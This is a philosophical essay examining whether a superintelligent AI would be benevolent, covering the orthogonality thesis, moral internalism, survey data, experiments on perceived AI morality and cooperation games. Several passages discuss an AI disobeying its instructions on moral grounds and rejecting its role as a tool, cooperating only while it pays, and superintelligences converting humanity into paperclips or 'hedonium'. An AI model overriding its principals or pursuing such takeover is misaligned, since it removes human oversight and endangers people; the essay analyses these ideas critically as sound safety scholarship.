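Philosophers still disagree about whether Hume was right. Bostrom cites several defences of the theory without adding his own, and says that his thesis does not depend on it. He also suggests that an intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires. It would then have no moral beliefs for step 3 to apply to. Danaher calls this weak, because Bostrom says it would help only if someone could build such a system to pursue any given goal, which nearly restates the orthogonality thesis. That criticism is fair. AIXI is a better example of what Bostrom seems to have in mind, since nothing in it looks much like a moral belief, but it doesn't show that such a mind could exist in our world.

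### How strong the motivation would have to be

Even if Hume was wrong and moral beliefs do motivate, they might not motivate enough. Lu defines internalism as the claim that a sincere moral judgment brings "at least a minimal motivation". The argument needs something close to Häggström's far stronger version, in which the agent is compelled to act.

The four-plan example shows how large the difference is. The strong planner's two best options were C, which makes 90 paperclips and helps nobody, and D, which makes 5 paperclips and helps 80 people. Suppose that the planner now judges that it ought to help people, and that this makes it willing to give up *w* paperclips for each person helped. Then C is worth 90 and D is worth 5 + 80*w*. It picks D only if

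5 + 80*w* > 90

which means that *w* has to be more than about 1.06. If *w* is 0.1, the planner is motivated to help people, just as internalism requires. But D is then worth only 13, so it picks C and helps nobody.

Greater intelligence can make this worse. If a still better planner finds a plan that makes 9,000 paperclips and helps nobody, *w* has to be more than about 112 before the planner will choose D. Its moral motive might be as strong as before, but the alternative to D would be more tempting.

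Still, even a weak motive to do right would lead a machine to spare people when doing so barely interfered with its other goals. Better search can also find ways to help that interfere less with those goals, as it did for the agent with mixed goals.

Other desires can override a weak moral motive, a possibility Bostrom mentions in defence of his thesis. Danaher doubts that they always could. He thinks a moral belief would give an agent a decisive reason to act, so if moral beliefs motivate at all, they probably motivate strongly. But people can regard a reason as decisive and still fail to act on it. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house may believe that the promise settles the matter and then stay in bed. The strength of a motive matches the importance of the reason only in an agent whose motives follow its judgments.

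Many internalists add a condition of roughly this kind. Dung describes conditional internalism, which says that a moral judgment motivates the person who makes it if that person is, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. The condition allows that someone with severe depression may sincerely judge that she ought to call her sister but feel no motivation to do anything.

It is hard to find a condition that supports the argument about superintelligence. If "psychologically normal" means normal for a human being, a machine may not qualify. "Practically rational" might mean good at choosing means to one's goals. A superintelligence would then qualify, but so would clever, callous people, who seem to be counterexamples to conditional internalism. If the phrase instead means that one's motives follow one's moral judgments, conditional internalism is true by definition, and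 we have no reason yet to think that a superintelligence would meet the condition.

Some versions of internalism say only that a person who makes a moral judgment has a *reason* to act on it. These versions don't show that intelligence brings benevolence either, since a paperclip maker could have an excellent reason to spare people and ignore it.

### The amoralist

Dung assumes, for the sake of argument, the strongest standard form of internalism, on which sincere moral judgments always motivate, with no further condition. He still thinks the argument fails. In his view, internalism limits what counts as a moral judgment, but it gives no basis for predicting how moral reasoning will affect a mind.

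The standard problem for internalism is the amoralist, someone who can say accurately what morality requires but is not moved by it. The amoralist could be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives her friends good ethical advice, but has no interest in following it herself. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples.

Strong internalists usually allow that such a professor could exist, but deny that she really judges that she ought to keep her promises. Perhaps she uses "ought" only in inverted commas, to mean what other people call right, or hasn't fully mastered moral language. Neither explanation implies that she is less intelligent or that her papers are worse.

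Dung then imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and, without hesitating, turns all humans into paperclips. Strong internalism allows this case. It implies only that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting."

A defender of the argument can reply that step 2 rules this machine out, because a superintelligence would *know* the moral truths and a machine that makes no moral judgments doesn't know them. But it is hard to say what this machine doesn't know. It can answer every moral question correctly, give the best arguments for its answers and predict what a good person would do. It lacks only the motivation, which more skill at prediction and planning would not supply. Even if we refused to call the machine a superintelligence for this reason, it could still outplan us.

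The argument therefore seems to use "know" in two senses. If knowing the moral truths means being able to state and explain them, a superintelligence would probably know them (assuming they can be discovered at all), but strong internalism gives us no reason to expect it to act on them. If knowing them includes being motivated by them, anyone who knows them is motivated by definition, but nobody has shown that intelligence brings this kind of knowledge. Müller and Cannon found a similar equivocation in the standard argument about AI risk.

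In one version of internalism that avoids this problem, moral understanding *produces* motivation, so anyone who fully understood how bad agony is would want to prevent it. This is a claim about how minds work, and it may be true of some minds. Someone passing a kidney stone wants the pain to stop without needing an argument, but that pain is their own. A torturer also understands that his victim's pain is terrible, and he uses that understanding to decide what to do next.

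A defender of the claim might say that the torturer doesn't *fully* understand. That could be right, but we would need a way to test for full understanding besides seeing whether he stops. Otherwise the claim would again be true only by definition. If full understanding requires having felt pain, a machine that feels nothing might never have it. Such a machine would fit Bostrom's description of a superb planner without moral comprehension. A machine that can feel pain might still care only about its own pain.

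### What philosophers think of the premises

None of the premises is a fringe view. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly divided about motivation, with 41.18% favouring internalism and 44.80% favouring externalism, the view that a person can sincerely make a moral judgment without being motivated to act on it.

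The argument needs both realism and internalism, and these figures do not tell us how many metaethicists accept both. If the same people answered both questions, the smallest possible overlap is

65.35 + 41.18 − 100 = 6.53%

and the largest is 41.18%, which would mean that every internalist was also a realist. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which suggests a figure below 27%. The conflict with Hume's theory may help to explain this. A realist usually thinks that moral judgments are beliefs, and if she also thinks that beliefs need a separate desire to motivate anyone, she has to be an externalist.

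Even people who accept both views may not accept everything the argument needs. The survey covered internalism in general, so those who supported internalism include philosophers who think the motivation is conditional or weak. It did not cover moral scepticism, though Dung says this view plays only a minor role in current debates. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* put support for cognitivism at 69.25%, but this is cognitivism in the usual sense, so the figure doesn't show that philosophers think we could discover the moral truths.

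Philosophers in general have similar views to the specialists. A commenter on Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* puts the share of all respondents who favour realism at 62.1%. According to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, 41.01% of the 1,429 respondents to that question favoured internalism, 39.33% favoured externalism and 11.69% were undecided. The page's comparison with 2009 also counts people who skipped the question or didn't know enough to answer it. On that measure, support for internalism fell from 34.91% to 29.63% and support for externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%.

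These figures are a good reason neither to dismiss the whole argument nor to be confident that it succeeds, though they are not the probabilities that the views are true.

### The weaker claim that moral facts make good behavior likely

Someone unsure about the premises can still take some comfort from them. Danaher's version concludes only that more intelligent agents are *more likely* to act on accurate moral beliefs, and Sekatskaya speaks of a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about morality. The orthogonality thesis contradicts neither claim.

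To estimate how likely this route is to produce a good machine, we can multiply three probabilities:

P(there are moral truths)
× P(the machine knows them, if there are any)
× P(this motivates it strongly enough, if it knows them)

If someone puts these probabilities at 60%, 50% and 30%, their product is 9%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the combined probability can be low even for someone who thinks moral realism is probably true. The machine could also turn out to be good for other reasons, such as its training, so 9% is not the total chance of a good result.

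Much of the uncertainty behind the 9% is about philosophical questions whose answers would be the same for every superintelligence. If there are no moral truths, for example, no superintelligence will learn any. The 9% therefore doesn't mean that nine out of every hundred superintelligences will be good, and people can't make themselves much safer by building several and hoping that at least one responds to the moral facts.

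Sekatskaya is also more cautious than most optimists about the step from knowledge to action. People often break moral rules, unlike physical laws, which nobody can break, and we can blame them only because they could have done otherwise. She therefore distinguishes recognising an obligation from being unable to violate it. This distinction is sensible, but it undermines her conclusion that, if there are objective moral truths and the AI is an agent, it will depart from human values only where those values are mistaken. A free agent could also recognise what is right and still do something else, as humans do.

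She adds that a genuine moral agent has a duty to pursue the good whatever anyone commands. That may be true, but an agent can neglect its duties, as people do. If a "genuine moral agent" is by definition one that does its duty, we can't tell from a superintelligence's intelligence alone whether it would be one.

Häggström is sceptical about the Moral Realism Tall Order but thinks it would be imprudent to give it a probability of zero. Let *t* be the probability that it is true. The total risk that AI destroys humanity is then

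*t* × (risk if it is true) + (1 − *t*) × (risk if it is false)

If the Tall Order would remove all risk of catastrophe, a 10% chance that it is true would lower a 20% risk to 18%. Häggström concludes that the possibility of moral realism makes a catastrophe less likely but does not eliminate the danger. He puts the actual risk over the next hundred years at around 10%, and he doubts that the Tall Order would remove all of it.

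### A moral machine might not be good for us

He questions what the true morality would tell a machine to do. Moral realism is only the claim that there are moral truths, and those truths might be unwelcome, though most people who hope for a moral superintelligence assume that it would protect them.

Häggström takes his main example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that the right thing to do is to produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, no matter whose they are. A superintelligence that acted on this would have a strong reason to turn all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the machine would kill everyone and turn their matter into hedonium, which would be morally right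 under the utilitarian assumption.

Hedonistic utilitarianism is controversial, and many people would treat this result as evidence against it. But a moral machine could also be bad for its makers under much more ordinary moral views. Sekatskaya points out that an AI would be obligated to disobey its instructions if it discovered that they conflicted with the moral truth. She expects one conflict to be about the AI itself, because a machine that regards itself as a moral agent would reject any values that treat it as a mere tool. If it were right, the companies that owned it might have to give it up, and everyone who depended on its work might have to do without it.

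Danaher raises the opposite possibility, that accurate moral beliefs would forbid nothing, though he thinks this is unlikely. If it is true, and becomes more obvious as intelligence increases, a superintelligence would conclude that everything is permitted. It could then do almost anything, including whatever it wanted to do before it started thinking about morality.

Dung accepts that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and says that in that case we probably ought not to resist. The position is consistent, and some moral realists would agree with it, but it doesn't reassure people who want to know whether they and their children will survive.

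Bostrom's book suggests a compromise in which a superintelligence turns almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but sets aside a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could live for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, so the moral loss would be proportionally tiny. But as Häggström explains, we would have this choice only if we could still decide what the machine valued. If every superintelligence that knew the moral truth had to act on it, and the truth was that pleasure should be maximized, the machine would convert the Milky Way too.

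## The claim that smarter agents tend to be kinder

A person with no view about moral facts can still expect a superintelligence to be kind, because most of the clever people they know are kind. Rafizadeh reasoned this way in his column. He was describing a tendency, which a few brilliant villains don't disprove as long as brilliant kind people outnumber them.

### Two worlds

Imagine two worlds, each with 1,000 less intelligent agents and 1,000 more intelligent ones. In both worlds, half of the less intelligent agents are benevolent. The worlds differ only in what the more intelligent agents are like:

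| | Less intelligent, benevolent | Less intelligent, not benevolent | More intelligent, benevolent | More intelligent, not benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind world | 500 | 500 | 990 | 10 |
| Cold world | 500 | 500 | 10 | 990 |

Every combination of intelligence and benevolence exists in both worlds, so the orthogonality thesis can be true in both. But the chance that one of the more intelligent agents is benevolent is 99% in the kind world and 1% in the cold one. The correlation between intelligence and benevolence, on a scale from −1 to 1, is about 0.56 in the kind world and −0.56 in the cold one.

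Suppose you don't know which world you live in and think the two equally likely. Then someone convinces you that the thesis is true. You should still think them equally likely, because

P(thesis | kind world) = P(thesis | cold world) = 1

A commenter on the forum post *Contra Nora Belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* also argued that the thesis is consistent with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1.

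The thesis can still change some people's minds. Suppose that you gave a 40% probability to the necessity claim, on which every superintelligence is benevolent, and thought that a superintelligence had a 50% chance of being benevolent if that claim was false. Your overall estimate would be

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%

If the thesis persuades you to give up the necessity claim, your estimate falls to 50%. You have lost a reason for confidence, but you haven't gained any reason to expect an uncaring machine. Armstrong was aiming for something close to this. In a note to his draft, he wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced people to argue for their view that a clever machine will find the right morality, "rather than just assuming it as the default position".

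### Sliding from possible to likely

Some critics accuse people who worry about AI of using the thesis to support more than it can. The critics say that, when challenged, these people defend the modest claim that an uncaring superintelligence is possible, but otherwise talk as if one were likely, or as if we could infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. The name of the thesis encourages this, since "orthogonal" can mean "uncorrelated" in statistics.

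Bostrom's and Armstrong's wording is partly to blame. Bostrom says clearly that the points on his graph represent "logically possible" agents, but later in the same paper he mentions "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis". The thesis doesn't imply statistical independence, because intelligence and benevolence are strongly related in both worlds above.

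Given the context, Bostrom probably did not mean that a superintelligence's goals are set at random. He is arguing in that sentence that people may be able to predict what a superintelligence will do despite the thesis. For example, if its designers are competent, we can predict its goal from what they wanted. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives.

In his abstract, Armstrong describes the thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence levels "are independent of each other", then says he will argue for a narrower version. In the draft, he had claimed that people able to build human-level AI could build it with any goal. In the published abstract, he narrowed this to "an extremely broad spectrum" of goals. But we can infer little about how often each goal occurs from the fact that a broad range of goals is possible.

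The critics are therefore right about some of the language, but Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments are about what is possible. It is easy to slip from claims about what is possible to claims about what is likely. Myers and Everett explain that the thesis is fully compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and morality. A few paragraphs later, they quote Armstrong's claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal *can exist*, and infer that knowing an AI's intelligence "should provide no diagnostic information about that agent's goals". This would be false in the kind world, where a randomly chosen agent has a 74.5% chance of being benevolent, and learning that it is one of the more intelligent ones raises the chance to 99%.

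### Aaronson's "Pretty Large Angle Thesis"

Even if the thesis doesn't contradict the tendency claim, the claim still needs support. Scott Aaronson (2023) gave several reasons to believe it in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. He is a computer scientist who was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote the post. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but rejects the orthogonality thesis "in its practically-relevant version". At most, he says, he believes in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

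The joke has an exact meaning in statistics, where a correlation can be represented as the cosine of an angle. An angle of 90° means no correlation, and 80° means a correlation of about 0.17. Aaronson doesn't say how large his angle is.

He compares the paperclip maximizer to a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and science but cares mostly about heroin. Such people exist, but he thinks something usually has to make intelligence and goals diverge that far. He also finds it odd that a machine would learn more moral philosophy than any human in order to deceive us, yet never use it to question its own goal. He acknowledges that this is possible but denies "that it's trivial."

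His main argument is about education:

1. If intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, education makes people better at getting what they want without making them want better things.
2. But education has also improved people's goals. It has broadened their empathy and led to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.
3. So intelligence and goals are related in practice.

Aaronson allows for exceptions. He thinks the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, who developed nuclear weapons for Pakistan, had never learned how to build them.

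The argument depends on step 2, but the history has another possible explanation. An eighteenth-century shopper who already hated cruelty might read about the sugar plantations and stop buying sugar. She may have the same final goal as before and have only learned what it requires. One commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a forum post that takes up Aaronson's argument, thought that many failures of cooperation happen because people are stupid, not just because they are evil. If so, educating people would do a lot of good even without changing what anyone ultimately wanted. A machine with no prior dislike of cruelty could learn the same facts about the plantations without gaining a reason to stop buying sugar.

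Education improves people's reasoning, but schools and books also teach values, and parents choose schools partly for that reason. If educated people are kinder, it may be because their teachers told them to be kind. The commenter was surprised that academics think college makes students more ethical, and called the idea "a hypothesis worth testing".

Aaronson's other evidence is the Second World War, which he calls a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". He says the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. He regards most Nazi professors as second-rate, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions.

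This argument is much weaker than the one about education. Many of the Allied scientists he lists were Jewish, and the Nazis persecuted Jews whatever their opinions. A government that drives out its best physicists loses their help even if physicists are no more moral than other people. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union. At most, the example shows that persecution can be self-defeating, which is a point about strategy.

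Aaronson says his view comes from childhood, when other children bullied him for being clever. He doesn't want to join the bullies by fearing a mind because of its intelligence, and he calls this an "emotional answer" to an emotional question. He has since become less sure of his position. In a later post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he didn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". In a comment below the post, he said he was skeptical of strong forms of the thesis but didn't think the answer was obvious.

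### Learning to think and learning to care

Aaronson describes a pattern but doesn't say much about what would cause it. In 2020, the philosopher Peter Railton suggested a possible cause, which Dung discusses.

Any capable learner has to notice which features of a situation matter, such as ice on the road for a driver or a host who has stopped smiling for a diplomat. Railton suggests that the capacities to respond to what matters for knowledge and to what matters ethically may have a common root. If so, neither would develop fully without the other, and engineers could not easily remove an AI's ethical responsiveness "without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

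As Dung reads him, Railton claims that AI systems would acquire appropriate moral abilities by default as they became superintelligent. Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence would be moral. Dung notes that Railton's claim is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis but would undermine the argument that AI threatens human existence.

Dung repeats his point that a machine that understands morality may have no motive to act on it. That is true, but it assumes that the machine already has its goal. Railton's hypothesis is about an earlier stage, when the machine is still learning. If it came to care about people while learning to think, it would never acquire the goal of making paperclips.

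The dispute depends on what Railton means by "responsive." A con artist responds to his victim's loneliness by noticing and exploiting it. If Railton means this kind of response, he is probably right that general intelligence requires it, but it wouldn't make a machine kind. If he means being moved to help, a responsive machine would be kind, but he would have to show that a learner without this concern would also be worse at thinking.

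Psychopaths seem to be a good test of the claim, because they lack concern for others. Myers and Everett cite research suggesting that people with psychopathy can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well. This is consistent with Railton's evidence, since a group can have cognitive deficits on average and still include some brilliant people. A claim about a tendency concerns the average, but the measured average depends on which psychopaths researchers study. If clever psychopaths are better at staying out of prison, for instance, a study of prisoners will make psychopaths look less intelligent than they are. Even if a lack of concern does go with poor learning, a brain abnormality might cause each of them separately, in which case an AI could lack concern and still learn well.

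*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes another way that intelligence and values could develop together. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being poisoned. The paper calls taste a "vicarious selector" because it rejects the berry before natural selection can eliminate the animal. Evolution produced many such selectors, including pain and fear. Perception evolved alongside them, so animals mainly notice what could help or harm them.

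These selectors often conflict, which the paper regards as an advantage. For example, a hungry animal moves towards food but retreats in fear when a twig cracks. An agent that cared about only one thing would have nothing to restrain it from extreme plans. According to the paper, it would also be less creative and adaptable, and therefore less intelligent. If this is right, we should expect the most intelligent agents to have many values, and a single-minded paperclip maker would be very unlikely.

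Chess programs are a problem for this argument. The paper estimates that a game of chess has about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible sequences of moves, far too many for any computer to examine. Yet chess programs easily beat the best human players with the single goal of winning. They judge which positions are promising, and every such judgment serves that goal. The paper says that rules of thumb like these don't obviously carry over to other subjects, which is a fair reply. A machine that has to deal with the whole world may need something more flexible, but even if it has many values, they need not include kindness, just as a cat's need not.

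### How much a human correlation could tell us

Suppose psychologists tested many people and found a correlation of 0.2 between intelligence and kindness. Intelligence would then account for only 4% of the variation in kindness (0.2² = 0.04).

If both traits followed a bell curve, people three standard deviations above average in intelligence, or about one person in 740, would on average be

0.2 × 3 = 0.6

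standard deviations kinder than the general population. But about 27% of these exceptionally clever people would still be *less* kind than the average person. The tendency would be real, and worth knowing about if you were choosing among thousands of strangers. It would be a poor reason to give one very clever stranger power over everyone else.

A superintelligence would also be far outside the range of the data. Extending the line to a mind thirty standard deviations above the human average in intelligence predicts six standard deviations more kindness, but the line might flatten or turn downwards long before that point.

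Even a correlation between intelligence and kindness would be hard to interpret. Clever people might score higher on a kindness questionnaire because they are better at guessing which answers sound kind. If psychologists counted donations to charity instead, clever people might give more because they earn more.

Rafizadeh had even weaker evidence, since he relied on his experience of the people he knew, and people can be poor judges of whether their clever acquaintances are kind.

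### Reading kindness into intelligence

Myers and Everett found that people infer morality from intelligence, in machines and in other people. They ran nine preregistered experiments and report 3,895 participants in total, though the sample sizes they list add up to 3,913.

In one experiment, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI to be extremely intelligent, some read that experts had found very low intelligence, and others read about morality instead. Participants expected the intelligent Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral than the unintelligent ones. The description of intelligence explained about 11% of the variation in their answers, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis.

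In another study, participants rated either Tom, an unintelligent man, or OmegaAI, an unintelligent AI. They rated the same character again after reading that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent. Their morality ratings rose, and the increase was about 0.9 points larger for OmegaAI than for Tom on a seven-point scale.

These participants might only have meant that an intelligent machine would know more about right and wrong, which is quite plausible. Myers and Everett therefore asked later participants about moral competence and moral motivation separately. Competence covered understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair. Myers and Everett also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve the agent's goals, whatever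 they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

Participants still inferred moral motivation. In the final experiment, 365 people said directly how much they thought a leap in intelligence would change an agent. The figures below are effect sizes, meaning the average expected change divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Expected change after the leap in intelligence | AI | Human |
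|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Dangerousness | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The last row suggests that participants weren't simply naive. They expected the intelligent AI to have better intentions but also to be more dangerous, which is a reasonable view of any powerful agent whose intentions you can't check.

People who notice one good trait in a person tend to assume others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Myers and Everett think this effect doesn't fully explain their results, because the ratings didn't all rise together. Raising an agent's morality changed its perceived intelligence more than raising its intelligence changed its perceived morality. Raising its intelligence also had a larger effect on its perceived moral competence than on its perceived moral motivation.

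The less intelligent agent in these experiments was very unintelligent, and an agent like that might not understand what harm is. Even if it had the best of intentions, it would be hard to describe as concerned with avoiding harm. Some of the increase in "motivation" may therefore be an increase in the understanding that such motives require. Comparing a clever agent with a brilliant one would avoid most of this problem.

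The experiments also can't show whether the participants were right to think that smarter machines tend to be kinder, since Myers and Everett measured people's beliefs about an imaginary machine rather than the morals of a real one.

The results do affect how much the intuition counts as evidence. An intuition supports a claim only if people would be less likely to have that intuition if the claim were false. No participant had ever encountered a superhuman AI, so none could have learned from experience what one is like. They seem to have applied a habit of thought that they also apply to people.

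Suppose 90% of people would have this intuition if smarter machines tended to be kinder, and 80% would have it if they didn't. Learning that someone has the intuition then multiplies the odds in favour of the tendency by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A person who started at 50% should move to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but the update has to be small if the habit produces the intuition in nearly everybody, whether or not the tendency is real.

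The habit also makes people's memories of clever acquaintances less reliable. If Rafizadeh expects intelligent people to be kind, he may interpret a clever friend's silence as tact and a dull friend's silence as indifference. People also infer intelligence from morality. Participants who read that Tom was immoral thought he was particularly unintelligent, and rated him well below an equally immoral AI. Aaronson may be right that most Nazi professors were second-rate, but people would tend to think this about Nazis anyway.

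### Why the human pattern might not carry over to machines

Even a well-established link between intelligence and kindness in humans might not hold for AI, because all the evidence for it would come from minds that are very similar to one another. Bostrom points out that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us but had nearly identical brains, with the same layers and the same kinds of neuron.

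The link between intelligence and kindness could come from a common cause. A child with enough food, a safe home and patient parents may grow up both cleverer and kinder than a child without them. The two traits would then go together even if neither affected the other. Giving an AI more processors would not improve both traits the way a good childhood may.

A randomised trial could rule out this explanation. Suppose that researchers gave a drug that raises intelligence to half of a large group of volunteers, and that these volunteers became kinder. This would show that intelligence makes *people* kinder. It still wouldn't settle the question about machines, because the effect might depend on something else that people have. As a crude model, suppose that

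help given = concern for others × skill at finding ways to help

Suppose the help someone gives equals their concern for others multiplied by their skill. Someone with a concern of 2 and a skill of 3 gives 6 units of help, and a drug that doubled their skill would raise that to 12. In a trial, the drug would make nearly everyone more helpful, because nearly everyone has some concern for others. A machine with a concern of zero would give no help, however skilled it became.

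In a comment that Aaronson praised, a reader of his post observed that evolution gave people their drives, both kind and competitive, whereas engineers will give machines theirs. This difference means we can't assume that machines will care about others just because we do, though it doesn't imply that they won't.

One reply to this line of argument is that a mind may be unable to become generally intelligent without some social feeling, or may do so only with great difficulty. Almost every general intelligence we know of has at least some social feeling, but they all come from the same evolutionary process, so this may be a coincidence of our history. The human evidence fits both explanations, since we have no general intelligence with a completely different origin to compare ourselves with.

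### Counting possible goals

Some people who worry about AI think a counting argument refutes the hope that superintelligent machines will be kind. There are a vast number of possible goals, and very few include human welfare. If a superintelligence could have any of these goals, they argue, it will almost certainly have one that leaves out human welfare.

The weak point is the step from "a machine could have any goal" to "its goal almost certainly won't be benevolent". If a machine draws its goal at random from a list of a million, ten of which are benevolent, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being benevolent. But that chance depends on how the list divides up the possible goals. Suppose the list has two entries, "make paperclips" and "help people", so half of the goals are benevolent. If we split the first entry into 99 colours of paperclip, the benevolent share falls to 1%, but if we instead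 split the second into 99 ways of helping people, it rises to 99%.

Listing every possible goal doesn't solve the problem, because there are infinitely many. For every whole number *n*, one goal is to make exactly *n* paperclips and ignore people, and another is to make the same number and look after people. We can pair these goals off and never run out of either kind, so in that sense there are as many benevolent goals as uncaring ones.

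We could weight goals the way AIXI weights hypotheses, halving a goal's weight for each additional bit it takes to describe. If the shortest description of a paperclip goal takes 100 bits and the shortest description of a benevolent goal takes 1,000, the paperclip goal gets 2^900 times as much weight. We could instead weight each goal by how much AI developers want their machines to have it, which would give benevolent goals a lot of weight. The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to prefer either method.

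A defender of the counting argument might reply that we don't need an exact method, because benevolence is demanding and a machine probably won't be benevolent unless something steers it that way. This is reasonable, but developers do try to steer their machines, and counting goals doesn't show how well they succeed.

Counting also addresses a different question from the tendency claim. Suppose that one in a million unintelligent machines is benevolent, and one in a thousand highly intelligent ones. Intelligence then makes benevolence a thousand times more likely, yet 999 of every thousand highly intelligent machines still don't care about us. Now suppose that 990 of every thousand machines are benevolent at both levels of intelligence. The tendency claim is false, but we are much safer. Someone deciding whether to fear superintelligence should care about the proportion of highly intelligent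 machines that are benevolent, and the tendency claim is only that this proportion is higher than among unintelligent machines.

### Whether ability and goals come from separate processes

A better argument against the tendency claim is based on how engineers make AI. If they give a system its abilities through one process and its goals through another, they could improve its abilities without affecting its goals. We would then have no reason to expect a system to be kind just because it is intelligent.

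Dung's account of reinforcement learning is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, since engineers can train a system to be excellent at collecting almost any reward. The reward can't be too rare, or the system gets too little feedback to learn from, but Dung doesn't mention any requirement that it be given for something good.

If he is right, then for any particular reward function we would expect

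P(benevolent | more intelligent) = P(benevolent | less intelligent)

This contradicts the claim that intelligence makes agents kinder, which the orthogonality thesis on its own can't do.

More intelligent machines might still be kinder on average, because the same engineers work on both their intelligence and their kindness. Expensive cars tend to have both powerful engines and good brakes, although a powerful engine does nothing to improve the brakes. Similarly, the companies with enough money to build the most intelligent systems may also spend the most on making them behave well. Myers and Everett explain the good behavior of today's more capable models largely in this way. They warn that people who credit the intelligence could wrongly expect good behavior from a capable model whose developer had cut its spending on safety.

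The two processes may not be completely separate, though, which is why Dung hedges his claim about real-world abilities. A system rewarded only for making paperclips might never learn to negotiate a contract or do original physics. Its engineers might have to reward it for many other things, and some of these rewards could shape its eventual goals. They wouldn't necessarily make it kind, since rewards for closing deals could produce a system whose goal is to close deals.

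Dung's reasoning is also harder to apply when a system learns from examples instead of rewards, because its final goal is then less clear. He cites a view that systems trained only on examples can't have goals at all. Large language models learn from both examples and rewards, and the text they learn from contains facts and values together.

We could test this by taking a highly capable AI that treats people well, retraining it to be callous, and then measuring its other abilities. It should become noticeably worse at reasoning and solving problems if Railton is right, but stay as clever as before if the processes are separate. Myers and Everett write that a capable model no longer shows the same moral alignment after fine-tuning removes its safety training. This suggests that intelligence isn't enough to keep a model's behavior good, but to test Railton's hypothesis we would also need to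 know how much ability the model lost.

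## The claim that intelligent agents will be kind because cooperation pays

A machine that cares about nobody may still treat people well if that is the best way to achieve its goal. This is the idea behind Rafizadeh's remark that a superior mind might find cruelty self-defeating. The machine only has to recognize that people will return its help and fight it if it harms them, which it can do without discovering any moral truth or changing its goal.

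In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2009), Waser repeats his 2008 argument that ethical behavior is an "attractor" for systems that pursue goals, meaning a state they tend to reach from many different starting points. He thinks people behave unethically only because they lack foresight and intelligence, so a machine with more of both should behave better. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), he says an agent can ignore other people's interests only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". A forum post called *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* likewise treats cooperation as the normal result in complex systems and the paperclip maximizer as a pathological exception.

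The orthogonality thesis doesn't contradict Waser's claim, because the thesis is about final goals and his claim is about conduct. He can accept that a highly intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only final goal, and still predict that it will keep its promises to the people who supply its steel. Armstrong, who defends the thesis, notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating "if cooperation no longer served its purpose", but we can't work out from the thesis when that would happen.

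A machine that cooperates only because cooperation benefits it isn't benevolent. Waser proposes to solve this problem by extending the definition of intelligence to include the desire to live and work with others and improve life for all, but changing the definition wouldn't make machines without that desire safe. Many people would be content with a machine that reliably behaved well for selfish reasons, though, so it matters whether cooperation would continue to benefit the machine.

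### Two players of equal strength

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Your payoff depends on both choices:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

If you play only once, you do better by defecting, whatever the other player does. The other player can reason the same way, so you both get 1 when you could both have had 3 by cooperating.

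Now suppose that the same two players meet round after round, and that a single defection ends their cooperation for good. Let *w* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It is below 1 if the player is impatient or thinks the game might end. The total payoffs are then

always cooperate: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + ... = 3/(1 − *w*)

defect now: 5 + *w* + *w*² + ... = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

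Cooperating is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If *w* is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. If *w* is 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25.

Even if both players were paperclip makers with no interest in each other's welfare, they would have good reason to cooperate. Waser is right that foresight can replace kindness as a reason to cooperate here. But constant defection is stable too, because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate. The players' intelligence doesn't guarantee that they will settle on cooperation.

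### Clever people in repeated games

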